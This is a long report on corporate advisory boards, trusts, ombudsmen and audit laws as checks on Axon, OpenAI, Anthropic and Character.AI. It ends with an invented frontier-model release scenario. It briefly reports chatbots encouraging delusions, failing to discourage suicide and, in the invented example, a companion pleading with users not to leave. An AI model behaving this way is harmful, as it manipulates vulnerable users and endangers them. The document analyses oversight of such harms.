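Axon, an Arizona company, is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board of academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. A civil rights coalition immediately objected, warning that an ethics process "will have no legitimacy" unless it centres on people in the most heavily policed communities (Michigan Public, 2018). The board seems to have taken the point seriously, as its members told Axon that its ultimate customer should be the community and not the police. Axon also set up a separate Community Advisory Coalition of local leaders.

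Barry Friedman, the law professor whose study of American police advisory boards questioned their usefulness, was one of the board's chairs. The board had an early success in 2019, when it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. But Axon said only that it would not sell such products "at this time", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

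The board probably influenced this decision, since Axon did what the board recommended and publicly connected its decision to the recommendation. But civil liberties groups were pushing in the same direction, and Axon's closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, has also kept proactive face recognition off its cameras, citing its own ethical principles. The advice was also fairly easy to accept in 2019, when the technology still performed poorly on live video.

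The board's members also credit it with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support legislation on licence plate readers. They say Axon rejected other advice but do not specify it in their resignation statement.

### The drone announcement

More than a year before the resignations, Axon told the board about an idea for a drone carrying a Taser, which police could use when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Members worried that police would misuse it, that it would make force more common, and that it would do the most harm in already heavily policed communities. In spring 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot. The minority had a serious argument, since a Taser is much less likely to kill than a gun. The majority knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so the board also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing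 a public report.

Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon would install them in advance in schools and other public places, with live-streaming cameras. The board had never considered this use, and it had warned Axon for years against real-time surveillance. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, "I begged Rick not to go public" before consulting the board, which its operating principles required.

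Nine members, most of the board, resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says they had always known their role was only advisory, but that the company had broken its commitment to consult them and seemed to be "trading on the tragedy". The Markup puts the board's size at 12, while the Policing Project's press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), puts it at 13.

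Axon paused the drone programme. The resignations were embarrassing and very well timed, but they may not have been the only cause, because the announcement had also alarmed many people outside the company.

Smith, Axon's chief executive, had promoted the idea for years. His 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, imagines a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. The board had succeeded in 2019 with a product that Axon could easily postpone, but in 2022 it was opposing an idea that mattered a great deal to Smith.

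Axon's interest in armed robots returned within a year. In April 2023 it described robots with less-lethal weapons as an early concept worth exploring, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A charitable foundation that owned Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the Taser drone project. Axon responded that a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had analysed, but did not give The Markup details of the analysis. As of its 2022–2023 annual report, Axon had not shipped any armed drones.

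In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports were also no longer on Axon's website.

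### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would wear them for the rest of the month. Whenever a camera was actively recording, software compared the faces in view with police mugshots. Officers received no alerts, and trained colleagues checked possible matches later. According to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado, one watch list had 6,341 people with a police warning such as "violent" or "escape risk", and another had 724 people wanted for serious crimes.

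The trial also affected people who were not on the lists, because the cameras scanned bystanders, victims and anyone else who came close to an officer during a call. These people had little chance to object beforehand, since police announced the trial only the day before it began.

Smith (2025) gives Axon's reasons in a blog post, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. He argues that the technology has become much more accurate, that rules for overseeing it are clearer, and that police want it. He calls the trial research, not a product launch, and says Axon chose Edmonton because its police already had experience with face recognition. The system would avoid wrong matches even if that meant missing some people on the lists, and a human would check every match. He also cites a survey in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help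 find missing people, but someone can believe that without wanting every body camera to scan faces.

Smith's position may be consistent with the board's 2019 objection, which was that the technology was too unreliable. A better technology might deserve a different answer, but the people who set that condition were no longer there to judge whether Axon had met it. Smith mentions "insights" from the new council but does not say what it advised. Friedman asked Axon to publish its accuracy tests and said legislators should debate the technology first. "They found an agency willing to go ahead," he said. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

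Local oversight was only partly effective. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, because it was only a test. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's impact assessment on 2 December, the day of the announcement. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that she said the police needed her approval before starting. The police maintained that submitting the assessment was enough.

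In April 2026, CBC News obtained police documents identifying the supplier of the matching software, which Axon had declined to name, as the Israeli company Corsight AI. A police force in England had paused its use of Corsight's software after an assessment identified possible demographic bias. In Edmonton, a fault stopped the matching for a week, and police asked for three more weeks of testing, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the police commission's chair disputed. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she calls it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she has seen in Canada.

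McLeod was still reviewing the project at that point (Taproot Edmonton, *Headlines*, 2026), and the police were due to report on the trial before taking any further action. In October, Axon (2026) announced a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, meant to support current and future AI features. This hardware could make face recognition easier to add, but it isn't evidence that Axon has decided to sell that feature.

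### Access, publicity and resignation

Both panels got much of their influence from access to the companies' products. DeepMind's reviewers could correct an ambiguous button because their experts had examined the app, and Axon's board could debate the drone more than a year before the public heard of it. But this did not give the panels access to the decisions that mattered most to them. Alphabet could reorganise DeepMind Health, and Smith could make an announcement, without giving the panels a chance to respond.

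Publicity let the panels reach people with more power than they had, such as regulators and legislators. It worked less well when few people were paying attention, as Huppert found. Publicity also depends on who keeps the documents. The DeepMind panel's reports are still available on a University of Cambridge website, whereas Axon could remove its board's reports from its own website.

Resignations attracted far more attention than either panel's ordinary work. They had some force at Axon because nine people left together, within four days of the announcement, and publicly explained why. Axon had also used the board as evidence that it was a responsible company, so losing most of the board hurt its reputation. Resignations had less effect in the public bodies already described. Two of Oakland's privacy commissioners left over surveillance, but the city council still approved the cameras,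 and Amsterdam continued testing its welfare algorithm after the Participation Council withdrew. Neither government depended on those volunteers for its reputation the way a company selling a controversial product might.

When Axon's critics resigned, however, they lost the ability to review its future products, and the company replaced them with a council that publishes less. By the time of the Edmonton trial, Friedman was commenting from outside on tests he had not seen. There is no direct evidence for it, but the threat of resigning may have been more valuable than resigning, because Axon had a reason to listen as long as it wanted the members to stay.

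### How long the promises lasted

| Voluntary commitment | Start | What ended or changed it | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's review panel | 2016 | Reorganisation in 2018 | 2½ years |
| Axon's original ethics board | 2018 | Mass resignation in June 2022 | 4 years |
| Axon's decision to keep face recognition off body cameras | 2019 | Field trial in December 2025 | 6 years |
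| Axon's pause on Taser drones | June 2022 | Renewed public interest in armed robots in April 2023 | 10 months |

These four cases, three of them from one company, are too few to estimate a typical lifespan. The decision on face recognition lasted longest, remaining in place for more than three years after the board that recommended it had ended. During that period, public opposition and the technology's poor accuracy probably did more to sustain the decision than any sense of obligation to the board.

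Meta's Oversight Board has stronger protection. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board to hear appeals about what people may post, and in 2019 committed $130 million to a trust that funds it. The company therefore cannot stop members' pay after an unwelcome ruling, although the board will eventually need more money. Meta must also obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. But the board's recommendations on general policy are only advisory, so Meta can change the rules for billions of people without the board's agreement. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes "hastily".

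DeepMind or Axon could have given their panels some of this protection while keeping the panels' wider choice of subjects. Money in a trust would have let DeepMind's reviewers continue for a year after the reorganisation and examine whether Google Health kept the earlier promises. Axon could have agreed by contract to publish its accuracy tests and let its board respond before putting face recognition on any police officer's camera. Neither arrangement would have stopped a company determined to break a promise, but each would have made it explain why publicly.

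## Who speaks for affected people at frontier AI companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In October 2025 OpenAI picked a council of experts to advise it on users' well-being, much as DeepMind Health and Axon had picked their own reviewers. Anthropic has given a trust the power to elect most of its directors.

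Affected people choose neither OpenAI's advisers nor Anthropic's trustees. The advisers contribute expertise, and the trustees can vote as owners do but have no share in the profits. Outside the companies, regulators and state attorneys general enforce the law, which covers only some of what users might object to. Affected people speak for themselves mainly by suing, usually after someone has been hurt.

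### OpenAI's well-being council

According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council advises the company, asks it questions and helps it define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The council's role is only advisory, and OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make" (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*). OpenAI did not promise to publish the council's advice or reply to it.

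The council had eight members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. By June 2026 OpenAI's page named six and did not mention anyone leaving. Three of the six are professors who study technology and mental health. The others are a researcher at a children's hospital, a neuroscientist at a non-profit concerned with children and AI, and a paediatrician who used to run a health foundation. All six are well qualified to judge what might harm a teenager. But OpenAI chose them for their expertise, not to speak for any group of users, and users cannot replace them.

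The council's members have had some influence on details. While OpenAI was developing parental controls, it asked several of them which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their child might be in distress. The company says their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. DeepMind's reviewers similarly influenced the buttons in a hospital app. In both cases the company had already decided to build the feature.

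### The plan for erotic chats

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and was not "the elected moral police of the world". The council's eight experts were not elected either, and adults who want the erotica feature count as affected people just as parents who fear it do. That is a fair reason not to give the council a veto. But Altman also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so OpenAI was not a neutral judge of what adults wanted.

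In January 2026, three months after publicly announcing the plan, OpenAI briefed the council on it, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. OpenAI still did slightly better than Axon, which had announced its plan to put Taser drones in schools without consulting its board about that use.

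The warning about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age-detection system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. Far fewer might have opened an erotic chat, but if one in twenty had, that would still be 600,000 minors.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system is foolproof, Engadget reports. Even if both statements are true, they support the council's objection, because at this scale an error rate of just 1% would let through a million minors a week. A stricter setting would catch more minors but would also treat more adults as children. The figures also exclude minors who use an adult's account.

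OpenAI had planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch, saying other work had priority, though The Decoder adds that internal concerns and technical problems played a part. The Financial Times then reported that the company had paused the project indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. In September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing restrictions remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

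The council objected and OpenAI eventually held back, but there is little evidence that the objection caused the decision. None of OpenAI's reported reasons involves the council, and a faulty age check and worried investors could explain the decision on their own. It may still have had an indirect effect. The Journal reported the council's objection, including the phrase "sexy suicide coach", between the first delay and the indefinite hold. That coverage may have worried investors, in which case the advice had more influence through the press than in the meeting.

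Outside groups can publish findings without waiting for a leak or an invitation. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, found that safeguards OpenAI had promised in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as described. However, such a group usually has to test a product that teenagers are already using.

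### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has much more power than OpenAI's council, but it is further removed from individual users. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors they elect increased in stages, and Anthropic announced that their appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined.

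Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that no trustee has a financial stake in it. Having no stake protects the trustees from investor pressure, but nobody outside the trust and the company has any part in choosing them. The trustees elect directors and advise the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI, so they can influence the release of a model only through that advice or those directors.

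Anthropic kept the trust when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Trustees may not directly hold company stock. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, and this power has no end date. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. This structure will give public shareholders almost no control over the company and no control at all to people who only use Claude or lose work to it.

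The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust's original rules, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change its terms without the trustees' consent. This was a failsafe against the trustees, and the required majority was to grow over time. If the rule still applies and the founders' share counts towards the majority, stockholders could not reach it without the founders. The founders could then protect the trust from impatient investors, but the trust would be a weaker check on them because it would depend on their support.

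Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public benefit as well as profit. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the stated benefit, and the best interests of people "materially affected" by what the company does. Those people could easily include a teenager who confides in a chatbot or a translator whom it replaces. However, affected people cannot enforce this duty, because the law allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to sue over how directors balance these interests.

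Anthropic says its trustees should balance the interests of the public with those of stockholders. The public includes people who would gain from a new model and people it would harm, so the trustees could approve a release that was bad for one group because they thought it was good for humanity. Someone who represented only the harmed group would at least have to argue that group's case.

### The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee

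OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The Foundation's board appoints the committee. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can demand extra safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. Neither the well-being council nor Anthropic's trustees directly hold such binding power over deployment decisions.

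The committee's independence is harder to judge. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but almost all the Foundation's other directors did when the terms took effect. Those directors would sometimes be checking decisions they shared responsibility for. But OpenAI made its commitments to two state officials, so it cannot quietly drop them as Axon dropped its old board's reports.

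The terms do not let affected people choose members, bring a complaint or obtain reasons for a decision. OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have the same unenforceable obligation to consider the people they affect. The committee covers safety and security, which could include the dangers of erotic chats for a lonely user but is less likely to include a dispute about whether schools or employers should use ChatGPT at all.

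### Lawsuits, regulators and government reviews

People outside the companies have more legal power, but they usually act late. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, a service whose users chat with invented characters, was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Their central allegation, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with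 states on industry-wide policies.

Attorneys general can investigate and sue without a company's permission, and voters elect most of them, but they don't specifically represent ChatGPT's users. They have to fit users' grievances into the laws they enforce, most often consumer protection and privacy laws, and they choose which grievances to pursue.

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Private plaintiffs speak for themselves, and a company has to answer them in court. But a lawsuit can end without resolving questions that matter to other users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The case was settled and dismissed in October 2026. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that it is still not known whether the company's dataset includes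 Setzer's chats or whether the company trained its models on them.

Governments can act earlier by examining a model before its release. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days in advance. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request.

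This is the strongest outside power over a release, but affected people know very little about how officials use it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing in November to release information on the framework. A parent, for example, cannot find out whether the reviewers consider risks to teenagers and has no formal way to ask them to.

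The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. ChatGPT has to undergo these audits only if the Commission designates all or part of it, and they cover only what is designated. The audited company pays the auditor, as in New York, and the service's users do not set the auditor's questions.

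### An ombudsman for Character.AI's users

Character.AI is not a frontier company, but its bankruptcy brought in a consumer privacy ombudsman, an officer whose role under American law is to inform the court about consumers' interests. Congress created the role after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell its customer list despite having promised not to. It applies when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way that conflicts with its privacy policy.

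The court orders the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, to appoint a neutral ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing on the sale, according to a summary of *Title 11, §332*. The ombudsman can speak at the hearing and must give the court information to help it assess the sale. That information can include the company's privacy policy, what consumers would gain or lose, and alternatives that would reduce the harm, according to FindLaw's *11 U.S.C. § 332*. The ombudsman cannot block the sale, but the judge can. None of the advisory bodies at DeepMind, Axon or OpenAI advised someone who, like the judge, had power over the company and no stake in it.

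| Date in 2026 | Step in the Character.AI case |
|---|---|
| 12 October | The company files for bankruptcy in Delaware |
| 14 October | 39 states and Washington, D.C. notify the court of their interest |
| 27 October | The US Trustee asks for an ombudsman |
| 30 October | The judge encourages the company to consider one but does not require it |
| 18 November | The US Trustee files notice of the ombudsman's appointment |
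| 20 November | The states object to the proposed sale |
| 2 December | The company announces the winning bids |
| 7–8 December | Scheduled hearing on the sale |

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, while trying to sell its assets. In one exchange quoted in the filing, the chatbot told a user, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes the filing in detail.

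By mid-November the judge had ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert. Oregon's justice department credits the urging of its attorney general and other states in *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). The US Trustee had also asked for the appointment, so the states should probably share the credit.

Thomson had 19 days between the notice of her appointment and the start of the hearing to consider a sale involving the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to children. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general, she is to report on privacy problems and propose protections before the company sells anything. News accounts up to 4 December describe this task but no findings, and the judge had not yet ruled, so it is too early to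 say whether she has changed anything.

The attorneys general have a better claim to influence. The first offer for Character.ai was $10 million, from the newly formed Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the offer depended on the court letting the chats transfer without asking users again, and that promises about their privacy would end when the deal closed. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the sale of user data. They asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them.

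Twelve days after that objection, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million and would not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports that the original proposal had included children's data until the attorneys general challenged it. The company did not explain the change, and Thomson's appointment may have contributed. Still, a change to a dated plan within two weeks of a specific objection is better evidence of influence than anything OpenAI's council can show.

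The concession has limits. The company can leave out only the accounts it knows belong to minors, and children often lie about their age online. It is also selling its AI models, which its own documentation says it trains on users' interactions. Jones points out that deleting a child's chats does not necessarily remove what a model learned from them. There are precedents for going further, such as the 2022 order that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, obtained requiring WW International to destroy models built with data from children under 13.

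Adults have gained less than children. The attorneys general spoke mostly about children, and Oregon's announced the ombudsman one day after launching a Keeping Kids Safe initiative. A 30-year-old who told a chatbot about an eating disorder also has a strong interest in privacy, but the new owner will get that conversation if the judge approves the sale.

Some users will want their data to move to the new owner. The company says it is not selling to a data buyer, and that the transfer lets people keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It has about 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on the service, and many would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years. An ombudsman can describe users' interests in privacy and in keeping their characters to the court, but does not have to ask users which matters more to them. Sydney Saubestre of the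 Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. The company could ask daily users with a single question in the app.

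## What these roles could do when a frontier model is released

Character.AI's users got an ombudsman only after the company went bankrupt. Someone who represented them from the start could have asked, before they wrote anything, what would happen to their chats.

The following example is invented. A company with a billion weekly users plans to release a general-purpose model with a companion feature, a character that remembers what users tell it and messages them when they have been away. The company expects lonely people to enjoy the feature and cancel their subscriptions less often.

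### Four roles in an invented release

Suppose the law gives four roles a part in the release.

An internal officer reviews how the company's plans would affect people and reports to the directors. The officer can only advise, but the directors must record their reasons if they reject the advice. This is required because many organisations do not always record their reasons when they overrule a data protection officer.

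A board of affected people has 24 members. Half are users chosen by lot from volunteers, and organisations of parents, teachers, patients and workers choose the rest. The company pays members in cash, because the shop vouchers that DeepMind Health gave its patient advisers disadvantaged the poorest. The board has no veto, but it can take a dispute to a neutral arbiter, as German works councils can over monitoring software. The arbiter must decide within 30 days, since conciliation in Germany can take months.

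Parliament could appoint an ombudsperson to investigate complaints, as Sweden's parliament does. The ombudsperson would have direct access to company records instead of relying on companies to hand them over, because Australian officials withheld legal advice from their country's ombudsman.

A public-interest auditor tests the model. New York's hiring auditors depend on the companies that choose them, so a public body assigns this auditor and pays the fee from a levy on AI companies.

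### Planning

Six months before launch, the officer reads the product proposal and sees that the team's target is minutes of use per day. The officer asks what the character will do when a user says goodbye, and advises the directors to choose a different target.

The company also sends the board a short description of the plan. The board needs time to consider it. Opponents of Oakland's police cameras had months to organise because the police had to publish their policy before the vote. The board can ask whether the company should build the feature at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised a similar question with staff who had no authority to answer it, so in this example the directors must reply.

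Before a product is released, the ombudsperson has no complaints about it to report, but can pass on complaints about earlier products, such as those from users who were distressed when an update changed a character's personality. The auditor specifies a few test results that the model must achieve before launch, because New York's law sets no pass mark for audits.

Nobody can stop the project at this stage. But changes are cheap, because the engineers have not built anything.

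### Testing

The company gives the feature to 5,000 volunteers for four weeks. If it seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, the expected number of cases is 5,000 × 4 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2, and the chance of seeing none is about 82%. The company would therefore learn very little about rare harms from a trial without incidents.

The auditor has to look for such harms deliberately. They could run hundreds of long conversations posing as someone who has stopped seeing friends, and read the company's unpublished test results. Board members also try the feature, because DeepMind's reviewers could correct an ambiguous button only after their experts had examined the app. A member who has recovered from an eating disorder may know which innocent-sounding questions to ask the character.

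The officer could ask how often the age check mistakes children for adults. The ombudsperson could test whether complaints sent through the form reach the right department, since most test calls about New York's hiring tools did not.

If the model misses a required result, it cannot launch until it passes or the arbiter allows an exception. The auditor reports the result but does not decide whether to allow an exception, because people should not review their own decisions. For the same reason, the chair of a German works council may not also be the data protection officer.

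### Launch

The model passes, but the board still objects to the character messaging users first, because this could draw back people who are trying to stop using it. The company replies that test users liked these messages best. The board takes the dispute to the arbiter, and meanwhile the company releases the model without the companion feature. Three weeks later the arbiter allows the feature on condition that these messages stay off until a user turns them on. Similarly, Oakland's council attached conditions to cameras it could have rejected.

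Some releases, such as a fix for a security flaw, cannot wait for the board. But if the company alone decides what is urgent, it can avoid the board whenever it likes. Detroit's surveillance law lets the police decide this for themselves. In this example, the ombudsperson therefore reviews every claim of urgency afterwards.

The company first gives the feature to 1% of its users, which limits the harm but also the evidence of harm. At the assumed rate, the feature would seriously harm 100 of these 10 million people in a week. If one in 100 of those harmed complains, the ombudsperson receives a single complaint, and the company may wrongly conclude that the release is going well.

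### A hundred complaints a week

When all billion users have the feature, the same assumptions give 10,000 people seriously harmed each week (1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000) and 100 complaints (10,000 ÷ 100).

Both rates are invented, and the complaint rate may be too high. Over three months, Australia's ombudsman received about one complaint for every 500 people who got a Robodebt debt in 2016, though some of those people did owe money.

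Suppose an investigator needs 20 hours per complaint to read the conversations, question the company, speak to the user or a relative and write a finding. If each investigator has 30 hours a week for complaints, handling 100 complaints in a week requires 100 × 20 ÷ 30, or about 67 investigators. The table shows how much this number changes under different assumptions, with staff numbers rounded up.

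| Complaints per harmed person | Complaints a week | Staff at 5 hours each | Staff at 20 hours each | Staff at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 20 | 4 | 14 | 27 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 17 | 67 | 134 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 167 | 667 | 1,334 |

These numbers don't include managers, translators or the staff needed to sort out complaints about bills or rude replies. If one user in a million sends such a complaint each week, that adds 1,000 messages a week.

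Even 67 investigators would miss the 9,900 harmed people who had not complained. The office could do more for them by looking for causes that complaints share. It might spend an hour on each of the 100 complaints and investigate 15 fully, which would take 400 hours and 14 investigators. Suppose 20 of the 100 complaints involve the character pleading with users not to leave. If the complaints are typical, the pleading harms about 2,000 people a week, so removing it would help far more people than resolving every complaint individually. The complaints may not be typical, because a worried parent is probably more likely to complain than a lonely adult.

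Some of these people would have come to harm even without the chatbot. The auditor can use company data to compare users who turned on the unprompted messages with those who did not, but the first group may have been lonelier from the start. A better test would offer the setting to a random half of new users.

The officer can urge the directors to remove the pleading immediately. If they refuse, the ombudsperson or the board can ask the arbiter to order the removal. The ombudsperson's public report must also list the questions that remain open, because the Australian ombudsman's silence about legality helped Robodebt look legitimate.

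### Who proposes audits

No country has all four roles, but some of the roles have supporters. The most detailed proposals are for audits. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier AI companies. His idea, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, is that companies should not "grade their own homework". AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

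Brundage, Dreksler and co-authors from more than 20 organisations set out the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The paper defines an audit as a check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit would also cover how the developer uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety.

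Such an audit could catch a company that breaks its promises. It may do little for the companion's users if the company has promised nothing about emotional dependence and no standard covers it. Audits of British councils' risk scoring had a similar limitation. Someone who represents users should therefore help write the standard. Some of the co-authors also work for organisations that might gain business from compulsory audits, such as the product-testing company UL Solutions.

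AVERI also hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits where the law does not. They might insist on good security because they would lose money without it. But they may have less reason to demand audits that check for harm to lonely teenagers, who are not business customers and whose harm may never lead to an insurance claim.

### Which laws require outside audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits start in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

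The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a text that predates the signed law, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under that text, the developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see all material reasonably needed, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the signed act bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

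The Illinois audit would probably miss the harm in the invented example. The earlier text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in "a single incident", kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or a model escaping control. A companion that harms 10,000 people a week, each in a separate conversation, does not fit this definition.

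A California law, SB 1119, is much closer to the example, although it covers companion chatbots in general. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must also undergo independent child safety audits, and the lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. According to CalMatters (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, who would have published a yearly report on them. Under the final law, the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents would therefore learn little from the audits, and the law's child safety rules do not cover adult users.

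Other measures prepare for audits without requiring them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia is studying how to license AI auditors and that California will ban unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. Another new California law sets up voluntary independent assessments, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

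State laws could still have wide effects. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reports. But Congress could override these laws. A federal bill published in June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

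### Vetoes and steering groups

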